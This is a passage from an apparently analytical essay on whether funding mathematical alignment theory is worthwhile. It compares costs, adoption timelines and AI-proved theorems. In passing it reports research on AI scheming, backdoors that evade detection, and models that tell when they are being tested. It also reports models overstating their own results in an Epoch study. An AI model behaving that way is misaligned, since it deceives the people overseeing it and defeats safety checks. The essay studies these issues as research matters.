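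Christiano thinks that if the programme is going to fail, there is a significant chance ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months. A funder could therefore pay for one year and decide on a second year after seeing whether anyone had matched sampling on the 432-parameter network. Another good result on random networks would be weaker grounds for renewal because it would leave the second bet largely untested.

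## Whether theorems change how AI systems are built

Even if ARC learned to calculate a model's failure rate from its weights, the method would improve safety only if a company used it on a real system. The chance that a company would do so is one of the least certain factors in the funder's calculation, and some of the best arguments that it is low come from people who work on alignment theory.

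### Experiments have produced most of the progress

Aaronson describes recent progress in alignment as "almost entirely empirical". Researchers have learned how to train models with human feedback, bypass their safeguards, provoke them into scheming and examine their internal workings, nearly all by trying things to see what worked. A funder who expected this to continue would pay for more experiments.

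But experimenters have also done nearly all the work, because so few people work on alignment theory. If theorists did 2 per cent of the research and made 2 per cent of the progress, they were as productive per person as everyone else. The record reflects where researchers have spent their time, so it is a poor guide to what another theorist would add.

Experiments may also become less useful as AI systems improve. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in issue 461 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, in June 2026 that the industry's habit of watching for failures and fixing them is roughly fine for today's systems. He wants better methods before AI systems start building large parts of their successors, and he welcomed Resolution for that reason. His support is encouraging, but it doesn't commit Anthropic to using anything Resolution produces.

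### Nobody can define the goal

Aaronson's point that nobody can state "this AI will do what I want" mathematically also holds for much ordinary software. Galois, a company that uses mathematics to check software, spent several years trying to define the PDF format. PDF has an official standard, but users tend to blame the program when a document won't open, so programs repair faulty files, and they do so in different ways. According to Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist*, the finished definition described neither what existing programs do nor what they should do.

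Harm in the physical world is even harder to define. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* criticises a proposal to require DNA synthesis machines to prove each sequence safe for humans before making it. Biologists do not know enough to define "safe" here. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* makes the same point about physics, chemistry and biology, none of which has a complete set of rules to reason from. A theorist can instead prove a system safe in a simplified model of the world, but someone must then show that the model is accurate.

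*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) adds that AI systems may change the preferences by which people judge them. An assistant that persuaded its users to care less about privacy would then score well on their new preferences. Systems that are safe individually can also cause harm collectively. If 1,000 AI agents each have a 99.9 per cent chance of getting through the day without a serious error, and their errors are independent, the chance that all of them do so is only 37 per cent. The paper argues that alignment research is still valuable, but that money should be spent now on making institutions and societies more resilient.

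A theorem can be useful without a definition of everything people want. The programming language Rust has a checker that guarantees a program will not make memory errors, a common cause of security holes. The program may still do something else its owner dislikes. A comparable guarantee for an AI system might be that it cannot send data outside a particular network. Debate theorems also avoid the need for a full definition, because they leave the verdict to a human judge.

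Nora Ammann, who directs ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, acknowledges in *Safeguarded AI* that as AI does more of the proving, trust increasingly depends on the specifications and assumptions. The programme is therefore funding tools that help people specify what they want and find cases they have overlooked. It is starting with cybersecurity, where one candidate is a verified firewall for connections to power grids and water systems. Such a firewall could protect people from attackers who use AI, but it would not show whether an AI system was aligned.

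A funder could ask each applicant to state in one plain sentence the property they hope to prove, then describe a disaster that could happen even if the property held. An applicant who cannot state the property has not yet found a theorem to prove, though finding one may itself be worth a grant.

### Real networks break the assumptions

Theorists have proved asymptotic guarantees for some forms of reinforcement learning. They have not done so for neural networks, and Resolution says it does not aim to. Even a small language model has a few billion parameters, which *Formal Verification is Overrated* describes as far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Most proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so a proof can be wrong about the program that runs. In the 16-bit format that many AI systems use, for example, 2,048 + 1 gives 2,048.

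Resolution plans to prove guarantees under simplifying assumptions about training, then change real training to fit those assumptions as closely as possible. Computer scientists did something similar with compilers, the programs that translate code for a machine to run. The designers of the programming language Algol 60 described its grammar in a precise notation, and Edward Irons, a graduate student at Yale, tried to build compilers directly from such descriptions. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a task that had once needed a large team became a homework exercise. The theory was useful because the designers had described the language in a form the theory covered.

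Rust is a more recent example, because its checker only works if programmers follow strict rules. But in both cases engineers got something they wanted, either less work or fewer bugs. An AI company that changed its training to suit a theorem might end up with a more expensive model and better evidence of safety, and customers may not pay for that evidence. Irving told 80,000 Hours that the methods that work for alignment may be slower than those that don't. He thinks a temporary pause in AI development could allow the use of methods that are two to ten times slower.

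A guarantee may also fail when its assumptions are only nearly true. In ARC's example of a catastrophe with three conditions, a single fault that triggered all three one time in a billion would make the true probability about a billion times higher than the estimate, even though the conditions would still be very nearly independent. Theorists can sometimes prove how much a guarantee weakens when an assumption is slightly wrong. A funder should ask for such a proof, or for an experiment that measures how wrong the assumption is.

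### Theory non-profits have not changed frontier AI

Resolution's founders say that none of the existing non-profits working on alignment theory has yet affected how deep learning works at the largest scale. They are raising money for a bigger organisation, so they have a reason to emphasise what small ones have failed to do. But some of them came from Timaeus, one of those non-profits, so they are also criticising their own record. Watermarking did reach products, but Aaronson designed his method while working at OpenAI, and the company acted only when the law required it.

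The record is too short to show that theory is useless. Suppose theory non-profits have put in 100 researcher-years so far, or 20 people for five years. If each researcher-year had a 3 per cent chance of producing something that a leading developer adopted, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance of no adoptions, so a much higher rate is unlikely. At $121,000 per researcher-year, a 3 per cent rate means one adoption per $4 million. The record therefore makes one adoption per $1 million unlikely, but it is consistent with one per $4 million or more.

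Political changes can also stop people from using theory, even when the mathematics might work. ARIA originally hoped to build agreement that companies should deploy powerful AI only through "gatekeepers", which would check it against mathematical specifications. Ammann now thinks timely international agreement is less likely, so the programme has turned to protecting society in other ways.

Theorists who spend time in companies may find it easier to get their results used. The National Research Council notes that theorists often moved between universities and industry, which helped them understand computer designers' problems. Aaronson's two years at OpenAI followed this pattern. Resolution has stayed outside the AI companies, partly so that it can speak freely if it finds that alignment is harder than the companies hope. A funder may want some theorists inside the companies to get methods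 adopted and others outside to give warnings.

### How long it takes to use a theorem

Supporters of theory often reply that it pays off eventually. The table gives approximate dates for four ideas.

| Idea | First results | Wide use | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public-key cryptography | 1976 | Late 1990s | About 20 years |
| Differential privacy | 2006 | 2014 to 2020 | 8 to 14 years |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | 1985 | Beginning now | About 40 years |
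| Proving that programs are correct | Late 1960s | Not yet | More than 55 years |

Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea of public-key cryptography in 1976, and the practical RSA method followed in 1978. As late as 1999, the National Research Council wrote that businesses and individuals had only recently begun to use cryptography widely.

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a claim is true without revealing anything else. In the test with the two balls, for example, the colour-blind checker learns that the colours differ but not which ball is red. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea in 1985. Forty years later, Google released code that lets people prove their age online without giving other personal details (Stapelberg, 2025, *Opening up ‘Zero-Knowledge Proof’ technology to promote privacy in age assurance*).

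Differential privacy spread faster. It adds random noise to published statistics so that they reveal very little about any one person. *Issues Encountered Deploying Differential Privacy* (2018) dates its first use to 2008, when the US Census Bureau launched an online map called OnTheMap. Google began using it in Chrome in 2014, and Apple and Microsoft had adopted it by 2017. The Census Bureau then applied it to the whole 2020 census, as its *Understanding Differential Privacy* describes.

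But users of differential privacy have often weakened the guarantee. A parameter, ε, sets how much one person's data can affect the results:

probability of a result with your data ≤ e^ε × probability of the same result without your data

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that your data are in a survey. The table uses median values of ε from *Differential Privacy Configurations Comparative Analysis* (2025) to show how confident the published results could make them.

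| Where ε comes from | Median ε | Highest possible confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Academic papers | 0.1 | 52% |
| Companies | 2.7 | 94% |
| Governments and non-profits | 5.8 | 99.7% |

These are upper limits, and most people's data would reveal less. Still, a guarantee that permits 99.7 per cent confidence is very different from the one in the papers. The Belfer Center (2024), a research centre at Harvard, notes that there are no accepted guidelines for choosing the parameter and that companies use weaker protection than researchers find acceptable. AI companies could weaken debate in the same way. In the earlier example, a 99 per cent chance of catching a lie took about 4,700 debates. A company that ran only 100 to save money could still say it used the method, but its chance of catching the lie could be as low as 9 per cent.

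### What the success stories leave out

Supporters of theory tend to choose examples that succeeded, which makes the usual wait look shorter than it is. The first three ideas in the table took about 25 years on average, using the longer figure for differential privacy. Adding program verification raises the average to at least 32 years, and it will keep rising until programmers use verification routinely. In 1999 verification was still too laborious for everyday programming. Galois says that almost none of the security-critical compilers and similar systems in use today has a proof of correctness. Some of the ideas behind verification spread much faster than the proofs, and students now learn them in introductory courses.

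Other theorems are never used. The National Science Foundation had funded nearly 400 projects in the theory of computing by 1980, but the National Research Council's history describes only a few of the results.

Kellogg Insight's *The Surprisingly Short Journey from Ivory Tower to Patent Office* (2017) describes a study of nearly 5 million patents and 32 million papers, so its findings don't depend on hand-picked examples. Of the papers with at least one citation, 80 per cent had some link to a later patent. That figure is generous, because it includes papers that connect to a patent only through a long chain of other papers. When a patent cited a paper directly, the average gap was about six years, while indirect links usually formed within 20 years. Patents in computer science were among the most likely to cite research, but papers in pure mathematics were the least likely to be cited directly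 by a patent.

### Whether theory can arrive in time

Irving told 80,000 Hours that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, will most likely arrive within two to three years, though he accepts that it could take ten. ARIA had set aside £18 million to train specialised AI systems for its mathematical tools. It cancelled that work less than two years after publishing the plan, because AI was progressing so rapidly that it expected ordinary models to gain many of the same abilities anyway.

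Suppose a funder puts the chance of superintelligence at 50 per cent by 2029, 75 per cent by 2033 and 95 per cent by 2047. A theorem from 2027 would then have a 50 per cent chance of changing how AI systems are built before superintelligence arrives if it took two years to be adopted, 25 per cent if it took six years, and 5 per cent if it took 20.

| Time from theorem to use | Year of use | Chance that it comes before superintelligence |
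|---|---|---|
| 2 years, like OnTheMap | 2029 | 50% |
| 6 years, like the average direct patent citation | 2033 | 25% |
| 20 years, like public-key cryptography | 2047 | 5% |

On these assumptions, a theorem that is first used after two years is worth ten times as much as an equally useful one that is first used after twenty. The forecasts are only guesses, but any funder who expects superintelligence soon should put a high value on how quickly a theorem can be used.

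AI safety has one advantage over public-key cryptography and zero-knowledge proofs, which needed many organisations to agree on standards. Only a handful of companies train the most capable AI systems, and any one of them could change its training without waiting for the others. OnTheMap took only two years partly because a single agency could decide to use the method.

Irving also thinks the mathematics may not need to be deep, and that someone who found a good way to describe systems that reason quickly and by rules of thumb might make progress in six months to a year. He may be too optimistic, but a funder who wants results soon should prefer projects that need a better definition to ones that need decades of new mathematics.

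### Theory could also speed up AI

Research meant to make AI safer can also make it more capable. ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme is building a toolkit for writing software that comes with a proof of correctness, and will make the code public. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, said that AI companies are eager for hard tasks on which to train their next models and could use the toolkit to improve the models' formal reasoning.

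Dalrymple considers this a "win-win". Models that are better at proofs would make the toolkit more valuable, and a proof checker is harder to cheat than a set of tests because a proof has to cover every case. This argument is good if the skill is mainly useful for verifying software. But Irving believes the planning skills needed for theorem-proving and coding overlap with those needed to run a company. If so, training on proofs could make AI systems more capable in general, even if no one used them to write safer software.

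Better safety methods could also bring releases forward. Suppose a company will release a new assistant once it fails on no more than one request in 10,000. A theorist finds a way to halve the failure rate, and the company reaches its target six months early. The public gets the assistant sooner, but it fails as often as it would have without the theorist's work. A company that wanted reliability beyond its target might release a safer assistant and still do so early. If a regulator tightened the limit to one failure in 20,000, the public would get the full benefit as a lower failure rate.

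Irving responds to the worry about capabilities by arguing that companies can already improve them well through trial and error. When DeepMind was developing its Go program AlphaGo, one version seemed superhuman after training against itself, then lost badly to a person. The engineers noticed and fixed the problem. A company that similarly misjudges the alignment of a superintelligent system might not get a second try. Capabilities researchers therefore need theorems less than alignment researchers do, and a given theorem should help them less.

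This is plausible on average, but the risk varies between topics. A proof that inspectors cannot find some kinds of hidden behaviour would do little to help anyone build a stronger model, whereas a theory of why networks learn some rules more easily than others could help developers train models more cheaply. Resolution plans to publish openly, but only after checking whether a result could do harm. A funder could require the same of its grantees and pay an outside expert to spend a day or two checking each paper, which would add little to the cost of a grant.

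### Studying systems that do not exist yet

The best argument for theory is that experiments can only use systems that exist. Irving sees three ways to learn about superintelligence before it is built. Companies can study the most capable models they have, researchers can design small experiments that imitate a problem they expect later, and theorists can describe a future system mathematically. He thinks the companies rely mainly on the first.

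Irving distrusts this approach partly because of his work on Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot, in about 2022. The team trained it to answer factual questions without saying racist things, then taught it to write poetry. It still avoided racism in its answers but wrote racist poems. The training did not carry over from answering questions to writing poetry, and the change from human-level AI to superintelligence may be much larger.

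Today's models are more capable than Sparrow and may generalise better. Irving recalls that Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, believed in 2018 or 2019 that good behaviour would carry over as models grew. If Amodei is right, experiments on current models are good evidence about later ones, and theory is worth much less. Irving thinks nobody has the data to settle this, because no existing system has gone through the change.

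Theorists have studied machines before anyone built them. Alan Turing proved in 1936, before general-purpose computers existed, that no program can always tell whether another program will finish, and his proof applies to every computer built since. In 1994 Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could break RSA encryption. Nobody has built such a computer yet, but engineers are already replacing RSA. *Our latest Linux Foundation Europe donation will build a more private digital world* (Shelat, 2026) reports that a body called the Post-Quantum Cryptography Alliance took over Google's zero-knowledge code in September 2026.

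Turing could define a computer exactly, and Shor could work out from the laws of quantum mechanics what a quantum computer would be able to do. Nobody has an exact description of a superintelligent system, so alignment theorists have to guess which of its features will matter. A correct proof about the wrong features could give false confidence.

Irving answers that engineers can predict how a steel beam will bend without a theory of its atoms. He hopes a theory of alignment can similarly ignore most of the details of a neural network. But engineers can also load a beam until it breaks and use the results to correct their equations, and nobody can safely test a superintelligence that way.

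Theorists can at least test their theories on surprising things that AI systems already do. In one experiment, a model trained to write insecure code also began to praise dictators. In another, a model trained on lists of numbers generated by a model with a preference for owls acquired the same preference. Irving wants a simple mathematical model of training that would reproduce both results. A theory built to fit known results is easy to overrate, though, so a funder could ask theorists to publish predictions about the next generation of AI models before their release. This would cost almost nothing and could expose a bad theory within a year.

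## What AI that proves theorems does to the case

Theorists spend much of their paid time looking for proofs, and AI has become very good at finding them. In September 2025 Aaronson wrote that AI could help a theorist get unstuck but almost certainly could not write a whole research paper that was correct and good (quoted in Willison 2025). By November 2026 AI had settled several of the most famous open questions in the field, including one that bears Aaronson's name.

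### What AI has proved

In the late 2000s, Aaronson and Andris Ambainis asked whether a quantum computer could answer yes-or-no questions about random data while reading exponentially less of it than an ordinary computer. They showed that it could not, provided a conjecture about polynomials was true. A quantum computer's chance of answering "yes" is a polynomial in the bits of its input, with values between 0 and 1. The conjecture was that if such a polynomial varies noticeably, at least one bit has a noticeable influence on it, however many bits there are.

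PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) gives an example with four bits, each 0 or 1:

0.1 + 0.5*x*₄ + 0.2*x*₁*x*₂ + 0.1*x*₃

Changing the fourth bit always moves the value by 0.5, and no other bit moves it by more than 0.2. An ordinary computer that reads only the fourth bit can therefore determine whether the value lies between 0.1 and 0.4 or between 0.6 and 0.9. With a larger polynomial, the computer can keep reading the most influential remaining bit until the value varies little.

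PSI (Physical Superintelligence) is a startup whose research system ran copies of a non-public Anthropic model and had a complete proof on the third day. The proof checker Lean accepted the proof. The system then improved the result twice while working on related problems.

OpenAI answered an older question about how few steps are needed to multiply two *n*-by-*n* matrices, or tables of numbers. The usual method takes about *n*³ steps. By 2024 theorists had lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.371, and many expected the lowest possible exponent to be 2. OpenAI's AI proved in October that 9/4 is achievable and in November that nothing lower is (Maier, 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*). Doubling the size of very large matrices therefore multiplies the work by about 4.8 at best, compared with 8 for the usual method. The discovery will not speed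 up practical computing. It surprised Aaronson, who had expected that proving the exponent is above 2 would be nearly as hard as resolving P versus NP, the most famous problem in the field.

These were two results among hundreds. OpenAI began training a new model on 28 August, and OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* reported on 21 September that the model had already resolved more than 100 long-standing problems. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) counts 372 results in OpenAI's release of 6 October. One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her.

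The results Aaronson picked out matter to a safety funder because they show that AI can now do much of the work a theory grant usually pays for, even though none of them concerns alignment.

### What the proofs cost and what people did

The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. OpenAI did not give a dollar price. If an hour costs $50, one attempt in twenty succeeds, and failures take as long as successes, each result would cost $3,000. A funder could then buy forty results for the cost of one postdoc for a year.

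PSI has not said what its three-day run cost. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), Aaronson says he does not know how much PSI's own system contributed and how much Anthropic's model did.

People still did a lot of the work before and after the proofs. Aaronson and Ambainis posed the conjecture and explained why it mattered, and PSI's proof builds on ideas from several earlier mathematicians. Four theorists at MIT and Stanford then wrote an exposition for other experts. *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4* (Shpilka, 2026) similarly explains OpenAI's October result and adds an explicit algorithm.

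University theorists can also work this way with a model that anyone can buy. In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a faster way to find the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network. As Aaronson (2026) recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, they credited the main ideas entirely to GPT-6.2 Astra. They checked the argument, then simplified and clarified it.

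The proofs can be slow to read. Moshkovitz found the Unique Games paper so badly written that she needed AI to help her read it. Aaronson thinks it may take years to understand the new proofs, though he now assumes any proof published by OpenAI or Anthropic is correct unless he hears otherwise (Aaronson, 2026, *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*). OpenAI plans to pay for workshops and conferences on understanding the major results.

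Lean, a proof checker, lets people trust a proof before anyone understands it. OpenAI withdrew three papers in October after someone found a sign error, and none of the three had been checked in Lean. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes how an outside group rebuilt the Lean proof of the matrix multiplication result from scratch and ran it through two separate checkers, both of which accepted it.

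Someone must still check that the statement Lean verified is the right one. The written theorem about matrices allows division, but the Lean version does not. This hardly matters for the exponent, because Volker Strassen showed in 1973 how to remove division from such methods. Alignment theorists have no comparable theorem to connect a debate between idealised players with one between two neural networks.

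### Cheap proofs and scarce definitions

One conclusion is that funders should stop paying people to prove things. If a public model can determine how much compute the weaker debater needs in prover-estimator debate, there is little point in funding a postdoc for two years to do it. A funder could give a model every precisely stated problem on UK AISI's list before awarding any grants for them. At the assumed $3,000 per solved problem, this would cost very little, and the problems the model didn't solve would be better candidates for a grant.

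Faster proofs can also make older theorems obsolete by refuting the assumptions behind them. OpenAI and Anthropic have disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long certain puzzles take to solve. Aaronson expects AI to find algorithms that break some of the encryption now in use. Many guarantees about watermarks and hidden backdoors assume that certain problems are hard, and would no longer hold if AI found fast ways to solve them. A funder should ask which assumptions a proposed theorem would rely on.

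The opposite conclusion is that AI has made people who choose good problems and definitions more valuable. Resolution suggests that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. Moshkovitz thinks mathematics might become "heavenly if you have vision/creative ideas that AI could help check and implement". Irving told 80,000 Hours that theory may be easier to automate than experiments, because a computer can check a proof and reward a model for getting it right.

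How much a theorist gains depends on how they spend their time. Suppose a theorist spends 60 per cent of a project looking for proofs, and AI cuts that time to a tenth. The project then takes 46 per cent as long, so the theorist can finish 2.2 times as many projects. If reading the AI's proofs adds 20 per cent of the original project time, the theorist can finish only 1.5 times as many. A theorist who only proves other people's conjectures would have much less to offer a funder.

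Three mistakes in alignment theory, all described in earlier sections, show what a proof checker can and cannot do:

- The first version of the prover-estimator theorem used the wrong definition of stability. Lean would probably have rejected the proof, but someone would still have had to find the right definition.
- The 2022 paper on backdoors never asked whether the secret key was any use to the person who held it. Lean could have accepted a proof that nobody can detect the backdoor without revealing this gap.
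- The no-coincidence conjecture for neural networks seems to be false as written, because of a counting mistake. An AI might disprove it in minutes and teach nobody anything about interpretability.

People had to know what the mathematics was for in order to fix the last two. A funder could therefore choose theorists partly by their definitions. An applicant might submit a one-page problem statement, and reviewers could run a model on it for a few hours to see whether the problem has a trivial answer.

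### Research that nobody can check

Irving himself co-wrote the best-known warning about automating alignment research, *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), with three colleagues at UK AISI. The paper distinguishes crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, from fuzzy ones, such as deciding what a result means for the safety of a real system. Experts can agree on whether someone has done a crisp task correctly. On the hardest fuzzy tasks, human judgement is systematically flawed, so training an AI to win approval may teach it to make mistakes that people do not notice.

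Many of these mistakes would come from combining evidence. Suppose three safety tests each miss a dangerous model one time in ten. If their errors are independent, all three miss it only once in 1,000 cases. But suppose all three assume that the model cannot tell when it is being tested. If there is a 5 per cent chance that this assumption is wrong, and all three tests fail when it is, the chance of missing the model is about 5 per cent, some fifty times higher. AI agents that share weights and training data are especially likely to make the same mistake.

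Theory helps a little here, because researchers have to state a theorem's assumptions, and a reviewer can see when two results share one. But deciding whether the assumptions fit a real model is still a fuzzy task. Bowkis and colleagues therefore support Irving's claim that proofs are easy to automate, but give little reason to think the rest of alignment theory is too.

Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, tested whether models could come up with a good idea of their own by asking them to invent a training method as good as a recent human-designed one, in which an AI learns from its own mistakes. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that the best attempt achieved 15 per cent of the human method's improvement, despite thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The models also tended to overstate their results.

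These models failed because they lacked a good enough idea, even though they could measure their progress. An AI looking for a useful definition of honesty would also need a good idea, but would have no score to guide it. However, this was a single task. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found in November that public models were quickly getting better at tasks relevant to AI research. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong), though, neither of the two leading models met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

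Experiments with a clear score can also be easy to automate. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes AI systems that reduced alignment failures which public benchmarks or auditing tools can measure. It covers ten such failures and includes the caveat that the results may not carry over to open-ended research. Theory therefore has an advantage over experiments that are hard to score, but not necessarily over those with a good benchmark.

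### Resolution's plan

Resolution, which launched in June 2026 as Sequent, is hiring 40 to 80 staff and also wants to show that AI can help it explore many lines of research at once. If it succeeds, it will try to raise at least ten times its initial $100 million to $150 million. Irving describes the greater use of AI as "pivoting more to the machines" after his team at UK AISI focused on bringing more people into the field.

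Resolution has not said how long the initial money should last, so nobody can work out its cost per head. For comparison, $100 million would pay 80 university postdocs for about ten years at $121,000 each. Resolution expects to spend heavily on using AI models, computing and engineers.

Resolution plans to use theory and experiments to check each other. A proof can rule out a bad idea before anyone pays for an experiment, and an experiment can show that a theorem's assumptions are unrealistic. It says that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments", but also that its theorems will describe toy systems and always need testing. It also plans to have models check work by models from other families, which should catch some mistakes that copies of the same model would share.

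Resolution gives several reasons for doing this in one large organisation:

- **Speed.** Groups that exchange ideas every six months would do so only six times in three years.
- **Combining ideas.** Singular learning theory might show when during training to influence a model, and scalable oversight might show what behaviour to aim for.
- **Security.** AI companies may share their best models only with organisations that can protect them.
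- **Fundraising.** Resolution thinks one large organisation can raise money for computing more easily than many small ones.

Security is the most convincing of these. If protecting a company's unreleased model costs $2 million a year, that is about $33,000 per researcher in a group of 60 but $333,000 in a group of six. Small groups might be able to share the cost, and Resolution hopes to share its tools with other organisations, but it does not yet know whether security rules would allow this.

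The argument about speed is weaker, because theorists from different groups can work in the same building for a semester, as they do at the Simons Institute. A large organisation may also pursue too few ideas, which is Resolution's own criticism of the AI companies. Resolution plans to give each research director a lot of freedom to prevent this. It is not confident that automation will work in time.

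### Whether theory is still cheap

Theory's cost advantage shrinks when a theorist needs access to powerful models. If a university postdoc spends $40,000 a year on that access, and overhead is 50 per cent, the postdoc costs $181,000 a year instead of $121,000. The experimenter in the earlier comparison cost $196,000, 62 per cent more than a theorist without AI but only 8 per cent more than a theorist with it. If the experimenter also spends $40,000 on models, the difference is 41 per cent.

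AI could still reduce the cost of each result. If it lets the theorist finish 2.2 times as many projects, each project costs about 30 per cent less. If the time needed to read the proofs limits the increase to 1.5 times, the extra output only just covers the extra cost. A funder could start by giving theorists $5,000 of model access and offer more to those who use it well.

A funder cannot always buy the best model, though. When OpenAI published its October results, it had not released the model it used, and PSI used an Anthropic model that is not for sale. AI companies would lose little by giving alignment researchers early access, and a funder with several grantees may be better able to negotiate this than a single professor.

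### Who can help within three years

Irving's forecast of superintelligence within two to three years means by the end of 2028 or 2029. A student who starts a five-year doctorate in September 2027 would finish in 2032. The table shows how much useful safety research four kinds of funding might produce before Irving's dates. It assumes 50 per cent overhead and the following:

- A new student needs two years of training before producing useful safety research, and a postdoc from another part of theory needs six months.
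- A visiting professor needs two weeks to get started. One visitor in four then spends half their time on safety for two years, at their university's expense.
- Spending $40,000 on model access makes someone who already works on safety 50 per cent more productive for a year.

| Funding | Start | Cost to the end of 2029 | Useful months by end of 2028 | Useful months by end of 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
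| New doctoral student | September 2027 | $175,000 | 0 | 4 |
| Two-year postdoc | September 2027 | $242,000 | 10 | 18 |
| Professor's ten-week visit | June 2027 | $69,000 | 4 | 5 |
| One year of model access | January 2027 | $60,000 | 6 | 6 |

By the end of 2029, a useful month costs about $44,000 from a new student, $14,000 from a visitor, $13,000 from a postdoc and $10,000 from model access. The last three are too close to rank with confidence. Model access helps only people who already have good problems to work on, and a funder would soon run out of such people. Visits are a good choice if they lead professors to change what they work on, but otherwise they cost more than twice as much per useful month.

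If Irving is wrong and superintelligence takes ten years, a new student becomes much better value. Five years of funding would cost $375,000 and produce about three years of useful research, or roughly $10,000 per useful month. The student might then spend a whole career on safety. A funder who is unsure when superintelligence will arrive has reason to support a few students as well as people who can help sooner.

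AI may also change what students learn. As a graduate student, Henry Yuen proved a weaker version of one of his favourite open problems, which OpenAI's AI later solved. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* (Yuen), he says the work taught him a lot of mathematics and showed him that he could solve hard problems. Resolution thinks researchers learn which problems to choose through long experience and close mentoring. If AI solves the problems students used to practise on, their supervisors will need other ways to teach that judgement.

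Funding a student who is already three years into a doctorate in theory might be better than funding a new one. Two years of funding would cost $150,000. If the student needed six months to learn about alignment, that would leave 18 useful months, at about $8,000 a month. The student could start as soon as their supervisor agreed, and would be free to take a postdoc in alignment by early 2029.

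## A worked comparison for a ten-million-dollar budget

With $10 million, a funder could make small grants to university theorists, pay for half of a $20 million interdisciplinary institute, fund safety experiments at universities, or back a non-profit that specialises in alignment theory. The table applies the product formula to each option. The costs per researcher-year are based on the prices used earlier, and the other inputs are invented to show how the calculation works.

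| | Small theory grants | Share of an institute | Experimental grants | Theory non-profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a researcher-year | $100,000 | $133,000 | $175,000 | $312,500 |
| Researcher-years for $10 million | 100 | 75 | 57 | 32 |
| × share additional and on safety | × 1/3 = 33 | × 1/6 = 12.5 | × 2/5 = 23 | × 1/2 = 16 |
| × chance of a useful result per year | × 5% = 1.7 | × 5% = 0.63 | × 10% = 2.3 | × 10% = 1.6 |
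| × chance of use | × 5% = 0.083 | × 10% = 0.063 | × 20% = 0.46 | × 10% = 0.16 |
| × cut in risk if used, in percentage points | × 0.2 = 0.017 | × 0.1 = 0.006 | × 0.05 = 0.023 | × 0.2 = 0.032 |

On these numbers, $10 million for the non-profit would lower a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe to 19.968 per cent.

The experimenters cost more than the university theorists because each gets $50,000 of computing, plus overhead. The non-profit's cost per person is close to that of a real non-profit. Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* gives a 2026 budget of $4.1 million for 12.93 full-time-equivalent staff, or $317,000 each, though Forethought does not do computer science theory.

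The inputs are invented and based on a few rough judgements. Students and new postdocs are rated less likely than senior staff to produce a useful result. Experiments are rated most likely to be used because AI companies already rely on them. A theorem that someone uses is given four times the effect of an experimental finding because it might still hold for systems that nobody can test yet. The institute scores poorly mainly because only a third of its research concerns safety, and half of that would have happened anyway. An institute that worked only on safety would score 0.019, slightly more than the small theory grants.

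### The break-even rule

Small theory grants buy about three times as many researcher-years as the theory non-profit, so they lose once each year is worth less than a third as much. The value of a year is the product of the remaining factors:

- University theorist: 1/3 × 5% × 5% × 0.2 = 0.00017 percentage points
- Non-profit theorist: 1/2 × 10% × 10% × 0.2 = 0.001 percentage points

The university year is worth a sixth as much, so the non-profit wins despite its higher price.

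If the same share of the work is additional for both options, the rule depends only on relevance, chance of success and chance of use. (The last row of the table takes the place of relevance here.) If the budget buys three times as many years of theory, theory still loses when the product of these three factors is less than a third of the alternative's. Three modest disadvantages are enough to make theory lose narrowly. If it is 69 per cent as relevant, as likely to succeed and as likely to be used as the alternative, each year of theory is worth 33 per cent as much.

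Small theory grants buy only 1.75 times as many researcher-years as the same money spent on experiments at the same university. A year of theory would therefore have to be worth at least 57 per cent as much as a year of experiments to match their value for money. With the inputs in the table, it is worth 42 per cent.

### Which input changes the ranking most

The next table varies one input at a time for the small theory grants. The price range comes from the earlier estimates, and the other ranges are illustrative.

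| Input | Low | High | High result divided by low result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a researcher-year | $77,000 | $122,500 | 1.6 |
| Share additional and on safety | 15% | 70% | 4.7 |
| Chance of a useful result per year | 1% | 10% | 10 |
| Chance of use | 1% | 20% | 20 |
| Cut in risk if used, in percentage points | 0.02 | 2 | 100 |

Price matters least in this comparison, although the case for theory starts with it. If nothing else changed, the cost of a researcher-year would have to fall to about $52,000 for small theory grants to match the non-profit. That is less than an American doctoral student costs with overhead at 15 per cent. Doubling the chance that the research is used, from 5 to 10 per cent, would be enough to match the non-profit without any change in price.

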